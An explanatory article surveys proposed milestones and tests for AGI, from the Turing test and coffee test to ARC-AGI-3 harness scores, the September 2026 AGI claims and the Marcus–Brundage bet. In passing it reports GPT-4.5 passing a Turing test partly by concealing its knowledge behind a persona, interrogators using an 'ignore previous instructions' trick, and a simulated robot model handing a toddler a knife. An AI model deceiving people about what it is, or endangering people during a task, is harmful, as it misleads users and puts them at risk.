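# Practical tests for AGI: video games, AI-written web content, Level 5 self-driving and other milestones

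## What is AGI, and why test for it with milestones?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does only one job or a few. Several large AI companies aim to build AGI, but researchers disagree about what would count, and some doubt that the term describes anything coherent. People who want to know how close AI has come therefore often set the definition aside and watch for milestones, which are concrete events such as AI becoming able to drive a car anywhere, transforming the video game industry, or writing most of the text on the internet.

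### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He used the term for systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people at tasks such as running a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

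The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He preferred Legg's suggestion to "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and partly because the opposite term, "weak AI", seemed a poor label for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

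Deep Blue was also part of the reason the term caught on. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought such projects had drawn the field away from its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told the magazine that she considered the term pejorative because it implied that everyone else's research was frivolous.

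The best-known definition today is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's, this definition is based on work, but "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that "economically valuable" contains a value judgement, because labour markets, regulation and social choices all affect which work has a price. For instance, the definition covers a nurse's paid care of an elderly parent but may exclude the same care given unpaid by a daughter. Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI.

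Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) compares the charter's definition with three others that set different thresholds. Researchers at Google DeepMind require AGI to match the median skilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton requires it to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues score AI on ten cognitive capabilities, with the human level set at 100%. GPT-5 scored 57%.

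People disagree about what counts as AGI partly because breadth and skill are separate scales. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares mainly about breadth and someone who cares mainly about skill can agree on every fact about a model but not on whether it is AGI.

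Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it includes physical tasks. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical tasks. Milestones such as driving or making coffee therefore test abilities that are central to AGI under some definitions but marginal under others.

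### Why people turn to milestones

In 1950, Alan Turing similarly replaced the question of whether machines can think with a clearer one, whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. A milestone gives people who disagree about intelligence something they can check. They might never agree on what "most economically valuable work" covers, but they can agree to check on 31 December 2030 whether any company has a car that drives itself on every kind of public road. They can write down in advance what evidence will decide the matter, name the year they expect it to happen, and bet.

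The software engineer Steve Newman argues in *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023) that milestones set in advance help to separate real advances from the constant flurry of announcements. They also make it harder to decide, once a machine has done something, that the task never needed intelligence. Declaring AGI without a milestone offers no such check. At the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He specified no definition, test or threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

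There are also practical reasons to test for AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that without empirical grounding, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers struggle to write good rules. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes turning the concept of AGI into something measurable as a critical bottleneck for the field. Milestones are one way to do this, but they don't settle the dispute over definitions, since anyone who proposes self-driving cars as the test has already taken a view on whether AGI includes driving.

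### Benchmarks, capability milestones and outcome milestones

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, an AI agent enters unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions and has to work out the goal and how the environment behaves. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but the score can depend heavily on the set-up. The AGI Society records that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, cautions against treating even a full score as proof of AGI.

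A capability milestone is a task that some AI system must demonstrably perform, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. One of Newman's examples is a robot that walks into a random house and does the laundry. Neither the robot nor its developers may have seen the house before, and the robot gets only a short talk with the owner, as a house-sitter might, about where things are and how the washing machine works. It has to succeed in several houses, but a single laboratory robot would be enough, even if none were ever sold.

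An outcome milestone is a change in the world that somebody must observe. Newman's example is AI displacing the people in a particular job, such as Google engineers at a given grade. Even when a system is capable of the work, employers have to adopt it and regulation may stand in the way, so Newman expects job displacement to be a lagging indicator in many occupations, changing only some time after AI becomes capable. Displacement can also happen before the technology is ready, if an overeager chief executive replaces staff with AI that cannot do the work. An earlier version of the essay, *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, makes the same distinction for the whole economy, between the share of activity that AIs "are capable of performing" and the share they actually perform.

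Level 5 self-driving, the video game industry and the AI-written internet often come up in the same conversations, but they differ in kind. Level 5 is a capability. It is the top grade on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and it means driving without a human driver wherever a typical person could drive. A car that did this would meet the milestone even if it cost too much for anyone to buy. (The scale has had an influence on AGI research as well: *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces to it the inspiration for "Levels of AGI", a DeepMind proposal to grade systems by stages.)

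A transformed game industry is an outcome that depends on what studios release, what players buy and how many people the studios employ. Fried reports that in a demonstration video, GPT-6 Astra built a 3D game while handling other tasks. This is evidence about a capability, but it doesn't show whether the industry has been transformed.

An internet written mostly by AI is also an outcome, and it is even less closely tied to ability. Language models can already write passable web pages. Whether their output makes up most of the web depends on how much it costs to produce, whether search engines list it, and how much people keep writing. Enough poor pages could push AI's share past half without any improvement in the models.

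Level 5 self-driving is a capability, and the corresponding outcome is the share of all miles that cars drive without a human driver. For video games, the outcome is a transformed industry and the capability is an AI system that can make a good game unaided. Arguments about whether "self-driving has arrived" often go wrong because one side is talking about what the cars can do and the other about how many are on the road.

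### Four requirements for a good milestone

Newman proposes that a milestone should ideally meet four requirements:

- It is clear, unambiguous and straightforward to evaluate.
- It indicates real impact on the economy and society.
- It measures the question of interest itself and not a proxy, meaning something easier to measure that stands in for it.
- It is not open to degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording by a trick or a fluke.

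Defining a clear milestone is harder than it looks. Newman would like to see an AI write a good novel, but he has no satisfactory test of "good". Sales would be a poor test, since a book by an AI could sell for fluky reasons. Calling an industry "transformed" is also unclear until someone attaches a number to it, as is calling a text "written by AI" when a person may have edited the draft.

The earlier version of the essay describes impact more broadly, allowing a milestone to mark either an effect on the economy and society or progress on a crucial capability. This wording is more useful for judging tests of AGI, because a system could advance greatly in reasoning or memory before it had any visible economic effect.

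The warning about proxies comes from experience. Chess seemed to require reasoning, and chess strength is easy to measure, so the game became a proxy for general reasoning. But programs with no general reasoning ability turned out to play excellent chess by searching through possible moves and using rules of thumb to rate positions. GPT-4 later passed the bar exam while lacking the memory and the reliable extended reasoning that legal practice demands. Exams work for people because a person who scores well tends to have other abilities that the exam does not test, but a machine that scores well may lack them. Newman adds that a closed domain with limited context makes a proxy easy to score but also allows solutions that do not carry over to the real world. He thinks it is no coincidence that AI had often beaten expectations on artificial problems while self-driving cars had consistently fallen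 short of them.

His example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. It would have met the milestone "the first published work of fiction by an AI", although it attracted interest only because a computer had written it. Any milestone that requires an AI to do something only once has this weakness. For example, an AI that gets a change accepted into a public software project may only have corrected a spelling mistake. Requiring the AI to repeat the task in varied conditions helps, which is why the laundry robot has to work in several houses.

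Newman also found a problem that his four requirements do not cover. Milestones based on real work tend to be "self-polluting", because the work changes as AI improves. Suppose a software project has 1,000 open requests for fixes and an AI system can handle 600 of them, for a score of 60%. Once the project has used the system to clear those 600, the same system scores zero on the remaining 400. Freelance marketplaces and job descriptions also shift towards work that AI cannot yet do.

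Newman concludes that only two milestones on his list, doing the laundry and acing the Putnam (a university mathematics competition), seem to meet every requirement. The Putnam is a doubtful choice because it is an exam with a closed set of questions, much like the bar exam, which he rejects as a proxy. According to figures that the AGI Society collected, GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but people still dispute whether it is AGI.

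### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Newman wrote his requirements to track progress towards real-world impact, and he regards a single litmus test for machine thinking as out of date. A milestone could therefore meet all four requirements without showing whether the system that passes it is AGI. To judge that, one needs to know whether the milestone is necessary for AGI, sufficient for it, or neither.

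A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot exist without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing. Being able to read is necessary for practising law but not sufficient, since plenty of people who can read are not lawyers. A system that fails a necessary milestone for AGI is not AGI, but one that passes may or may not be. A system that passes a sufficient milestone is AGI, but one that fails may still be AGI.

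Deep Blue disproved the view that chess was a sufficient test of general reasoning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes a similar claim about language. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, and he concludes that AGI arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

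Whether AGI must pass a given milestone depends on how AGI is defined. Under OpenAI's charter, it must outperform people at most economically valuable work, so hardly any single task is necessary. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to drive through a snowstorm. Under a stricter definition, AGI must match every human cognitive ability, so one failure is enough to rule a system out. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied roughly that standard when he told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

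Outcome milestones are rarely necessary or sufficient for AGI. AGI could exist in a laboratory for some time before any industry changed, and cheap narrow tools could change an industry without AGI. Outcomes can still be evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the outcome is with AGI than without it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI exists. If she thinks an outcome has a 90% chance of occurring with AGI and a 30% chance without it, seeing it should raise her estimate to about 43%. If she puts the chance without AGI at 85%, seeing it should raise her estimate to only about 21%.

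## Which single tests have been proposed, and which have been passed?

Researchers have proposed single tests of machine intelligence since 1950. Language models have passed the oldest, Alan Turing's imitation game, at least in a five-minute version. Robots can now do several parts of the "coffee test" separately, but there is no clear public record of a robot completing the whole test. There is also no record of a machine earning a university degree as an ordinary student, or matching a skilled professional on a multi-day remote job set by a judge.

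### Turing's imitation game

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both try to persuade the interrogator that they are the human, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which. Turing meant the test to be very broad, because the interrogator could raise almost any subject that people discuss in writing. Some critics have thought it too easy because judges are fallible, while others have thought it too hard because the machine has to deceive and the person only has to be honest.

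Early results supported the first complaint. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, answered with questions such as "Why do you think that is?", which hid its weak grasp of language, and some users believed it understood them. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman officially passed a live Turing test competition while lacking most human cognitive skills, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) adds that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition built on Turing's game, needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges.

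Large language models renewed interest in the Turing test. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler two-party version, in which each participant talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA. Turing's three-party version is harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

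Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran that version with 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator talked to a person and one of several AI systems side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, interrogators picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions. Random guessing would produce 50%, but interrogators picked the chatbot ELIZA only 23% of the time, so they were not simply guessing.

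The character made a large difference to GPT-4.5's results. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints the instructions, which were to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, makes little effort to seem human and has no "expansive world knowledge". Without the character, GPT-4.5 beat real people 36% of the time overall. Among the students, its rate fell from 69% to 28%.

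The questions asked also limit what the result means. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a standard trick such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, but few did either. Some correctly identified the human because the person didn't know something an AI should know. GPT-4.5 probably won in part by hiding what it knew. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, or whether a system can stand in for a person unnoticed. That ability matters for fraud and some jobs, but five minutes of small talk reveals little about whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task.

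### Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The coffee test, which adds physical competence, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. Scientific American notes that people often attribute the test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) dates his prediction that robots would "never" make a cup of coffee to 2007. People find the task easy because they know roughly how homes work. A robot has to find the kitchen, guess which cupboard holds the mugs, work out an unfamiliar coffee machine and handle hot water safely.

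A robotic arm at the University of Edinburgh has come close to passing the coffee-making part of the test, though it can't walk into a stranger's home. It interprets a verbal instruction, searches the kitchen for a mug and works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then mixes measured amounts of coffee from a jar and water from a kettle, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines*.

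As recently as May 2026, the Orlando television station WFTV reported that the harder challenge for home robots was to enter an unfamiliar home, remember where things are and finish a task after something has changed. Companies have since reported progress. In September, Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the robot maker Figure, posted four hours of video of a humanoid working in 30 rented homes around San Francisco with no new training for them. His posts included no success rate. In November, Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reported a figure of 91% for a robot running Apple's HALO system in real interiors that were new to it, after training in 1,000 virtual homes. A San Francisco company is even betting that humanoids can clean people's homes as a service, as Frandino (2026) reported in *Can a humanoid robot clean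 your house?*

None of this counts as a pass, because the test requires a robot to complete every stage in one visit, and the errors compound. A robot that succeeded at each of six stages 91% of the time would make a cup of coffee on only about 57% of visits.

*Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, tested a model's thinking separately from physical handling by having a person act as its body. One commenter later tried it with GPT-5.5 and had coffee in six minutes. The model forgot to tell the commenter to open the kettle before turning on the tap, but corrected itself when the commenter asked how to get the water in. It also looked for cups in the wrong place after seeing the right cabinet. Its planning was nearly good enough, but it had help from a person who noticed that the kettle was shut.

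In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations designed to bring out failures. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation and had to notice things for themselves, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The paper also notes that off-the-shelf models have improved quickly at controlling robots, and that GPT-6 Astra has beaten specialised robot models at handling objects.

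### Earning a degree and holding a remote job

Ben Goertzel proposed the robot college student test in 2012. A machine would enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree. Language models can already pass many university exams, but Goertzel's test also requires the machine to keep learning across several subjects, remember first-year material in the third year, and cope with group projects and laboratory classes. The test would take about as long as a human degree, so it is poorly suited to a model that its developer will replace within months.

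In January 2026, Ng proposed a quicker test of sustained work. His Turing-AGI Test gives the subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, a computer with internet access, a browser and software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. The judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

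Ng objects to benchmarks mainly because developers see the test sets and end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. He also thinks any fixed set measures only "one narrow sliver of intelligence". He wants judges to be free to ask whatever they like, as in Turing's test, but wants the AI to do useful work instead of deceiving them. He would welcome a competition that every AI failed, because he thinks hype about AGI is misleading students about what to study and chief executives about where to invest.

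The proposal doesn't specify how many jobs an AI must do. Success at one, such as call-centre work, wouldn't meet Ng's own definition of AGI, which is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A convincing version would need many unrelated jobs, with skilled people to compare against in each, and would be expensive. For now, the nearest evidence comes from benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, according to results collected by the AGI Society. But OSWorld 2.0 is a fixed set of tasks and doesn't include the proposal's several days of training and feedback from one judge.

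### The Metaculus questions

Another approach is to bundle several tests together, so that a system can't pass by being good at one thing. The forecasting website Metaculus hosts two questions of this kind. The easier one, which Anthony (2020) posted as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single AI system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

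- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award.
- Score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for instance, "it" has to be the trophy.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages.
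- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system that can do all four, and these are three different models.

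The Turing item is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, with a judge who is trying to expose the machine. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators, however, were chatting about their day.

The Atari game was a famous challenge for AI in the 2010s because the player has to explore for a long time before earning any points. A company selling a language model in 2026 has little reason to test it on one old game under these exact conditions. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* concluded that Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, satisfied the item's original intention but struggled with the exact challenge. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten *Pokémon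 FireRed*, a much longer game, but this doesn't meet the requirement to play the Atari game.

One such item can delay the whole question, which resolves only when a system has met every condition. Suppose that by a certain date each of three items has a 95% chance of being met and the fourth has a 40% chance. If the items are independent, the chance that all four are met is about 34%. Even if the other three were certain to be met, it would rise only to 40%.

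The forecasts moved later during 2025 even as models improved. In February the median forecast on Metaculus was 2026. By September it was April 2027, and by late October it was October 2027. The dates alone don't show whether forecasters became more pessimistic about AI or realised that nobody was in a hurry to run the remaining test.

The harder question, about the first general AI system, also has four items. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio. It must assemble a detailed model car from the instructions, when it has suitable robotic hardware. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems. The model car is the unusual item here, because a system could outperform people at every desk job and still fail for lack of dexterity. In late October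 2025, the median forecast for this question was June 2033.

According to a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system*, a public demonstration has to meet all the criteria, but the question can also resolve if the developers credibly state that their system could meet them, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does. The question could therefore resolve without a developer building the car. The developers' statement has to address these criteria, so a general announcement that AGI has arrived would not be enough.

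### The claims of September 2026

At the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman said that people might later see this model as the point when AGI was created, and that he personally thought "we're there". He particularly emphasized the model's ability to operate a computer, according to Information Age.

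Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was less cautious and wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang's post also promoted the next 400,000 chips. He offered no test to check the claim, though his financial interest in it doesn't make it false.

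It was Huang's second such claim of the year. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Kahn reports that later in the conversation Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Huang also called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call, according to TechSpot (2026).

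The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang's September claim came with "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester agrees in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that the claim sounded like marketing, but accuses critics such as Marcus of moving the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence. Forrester is right that a critic who rejects every claim without setting a threshold is no easier to check than Huang. But Marcus has set one, using ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote down for a bet.

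On 10 September the AGI Society stated that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. Its list includes the imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student test, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, the Marcus–Brundage tasks and newer benchmarks.

Direct evidence on Astra came almost entirely from benchmarks. ARC Prize had tested it independently on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had published results for mathematics, computer use and professional work. The society could point only to earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. No one had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

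Results from earlier models are a less reliable guide to Astra's performance than they might seem. A newer model is usually more capable, but the imitation game rewards a convincing manner. GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than real people when researchers gave it a persona, and less often than them without one. Someone would have to run the test on Astra to know how it does.

The society raised a related problem about mathematics. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The society notes that the proof is still subject to independent scrutiny. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show that Astra could have found it. As with Mollick's count, achievements by several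 systems don't show that any one of them is general.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments, provided the strongest direct evidence for the September claims. In spring 2026, when the test was new, even the top models scored below 1%, and its creator, François Chollet, said a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

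Astra's score rose to either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's adapter preserves that hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

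The effect resembles giving a person a puzzle and wiping her memory after every few moves, so that she has only her notepad to go on. If she forgets to write down that the red lever opens the left door, she has to discover it again. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the results suggest that memory was the main obstacle:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
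|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did well with the adapter even when it barely reasoned before each move, but it scored less than two-thirds of the maximum with the standard harness, even using the most intensive reasoning.

Other models have made similarly large gains. OpenAI had already found in July that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

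People disagree about which of Astra's scores to count. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes that number to the software. Astra solved the puzzles itself, though, and OpenAI's adapter let it keep its own reasoning, much as human players keep their memories. The higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in normal use. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because they all face the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the test with the standard harness.

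Even a full score with the standard harness wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Within the test, Astra with OpenAI's adapter already needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

ARC-AGI-3 covers too narrow a range of tasks to test for "any skill". Its environments are turn-based, with fixed rules and definite goals, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A robot in a stranger's kitchen or a call-centre operator with an angry customer can't rely on that. Walsh, the AI researcher who doubted Brockman's claim, told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out many other abilities. He suspects there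 will never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name.

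## What do the public bets on AGI require, and who is ahead?

The main public bet on AGI still running is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus is ahead on the public evidence, although AI can probably do one of the tasks already and Brundage has another year. In 2022, Marcus also challenged Elon Musk to a bet, but Musk didn't take it up. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet against rapid progress that same year and conceded in 2023.

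A bet adds a deadline, stakes, judges and written resolution criteria to a test. Without a deadline, someone who predicts that AI will "soon" write good novels can always wait another year. People who exaggerate risk losing their stake, and the odds a person accepts limit the probability she can sensibly assign to the outcome. Judges decide cases that the written criteria don't cover. ARC-AGI-3 has precise scoring but no deadline, so nobody would have lost anything if models had taken ten years to solve it. Greg Brockman's and Jensen Huang's announcements of AGI had no deadline, stakes, judges or written criteria.

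### Marcus's offer to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely be here by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against him, and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set out five tasks, which Marcus had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. An AI would have to do at least three:

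- Watch films and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
- Read novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen, a nod to Steve Wozniak's coffee test.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries.
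- Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that software can check.

Within days other experts had raised the pool to $500,000. The writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on his website beside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Ben Goertzel tweeted that the tests would signify real progress. Musk had not replied by the time the article appeared on 3 June.

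Musk did not respond to the offered bet, so neither side is ahead. His silence is weak evidence about what he believed, since $500,000 means little to someone so rich. The offer is more useful as a definition of AGI. It required only three of five tasks, so a system could count as AGI without passing the kitchen task.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's offer

Barnett and Besiroglu, two researchers who study trends in AI, addressed their 2022 offer to people who expected AGI within a few years. They didn't try to describe AGI itself. They listed developments that ought to come first if it were close, with 2026 and 2030 as the dates to check:

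- A model, or several working together, scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.
- An AI laboratory trains a single model with more than 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent from cloud providers.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.
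- An AI wins a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge, based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the questions were clearly not in its training data.
- A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads them from an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, breaking none and taking less than 120% of the average human time.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

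Both men conceded in 2023, well before the first date. They conceded only that AI was improving faster than they had expected, not that AGI had arrived. The mathematics conditions soon looked far more achievable than they had in 2022. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems. But they wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and the Grand Challenge called for proofs that a computer could check, so a strict judge could have refused to count them.

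Unlike the other conditions, the spending condition measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do, so a laboratory could meet it with a disappointing model. Fried reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost $7.2 million a day, and a training run would reach $1 billion in about 139 days.

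### The terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet

Brundage worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and left in October 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published that December, he and Marcus set out their terms. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

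A panel that both men accept will decide the result. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone they like and may take months. They must decide whether each task is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if no company has built a product for it. This avoids the problem with Metaculus's Atari game, which nobody has much reason to test.

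The terms also limit specialisation. Developers can't use ten completely separate systems, one for each task, but they may adapt a system to a task to some degree. Marcus and Brundage compare this to people, who can't write an excellent screenplay without ever having seen a film. The judges decide how much adaptation is too much.

The bet between Marcus and Brundage reuses four of the five tasks from the Musk offer and leaves out the cooking task. They excluded physical tasks because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This makes the bet a cleaner test of software, but Brundage could win even if no robot could make a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a win would not satisfy anyone whose definition of AGI includes physical work.

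### What the stakes imply

Let *p* be the probability that AI can do at least eight of the tasks in time. Brundage gains $2,000 with probability *p* and loses $20,000 with probability 1 − *p*. He breaks even when

2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), so *p* = 20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91%.

Brundage's side is a good bet only for someone who puts AI's chance of success above 91%, and anyone who puts it lower would expect to gain by taking Marcus's side. At 80%, for example, the expected gain from Marcus's side is $2,400, because a 20% chance of winning $20,000 is worth $4,000 and an 80% chance of losing $2,000 subtracts $1,600.

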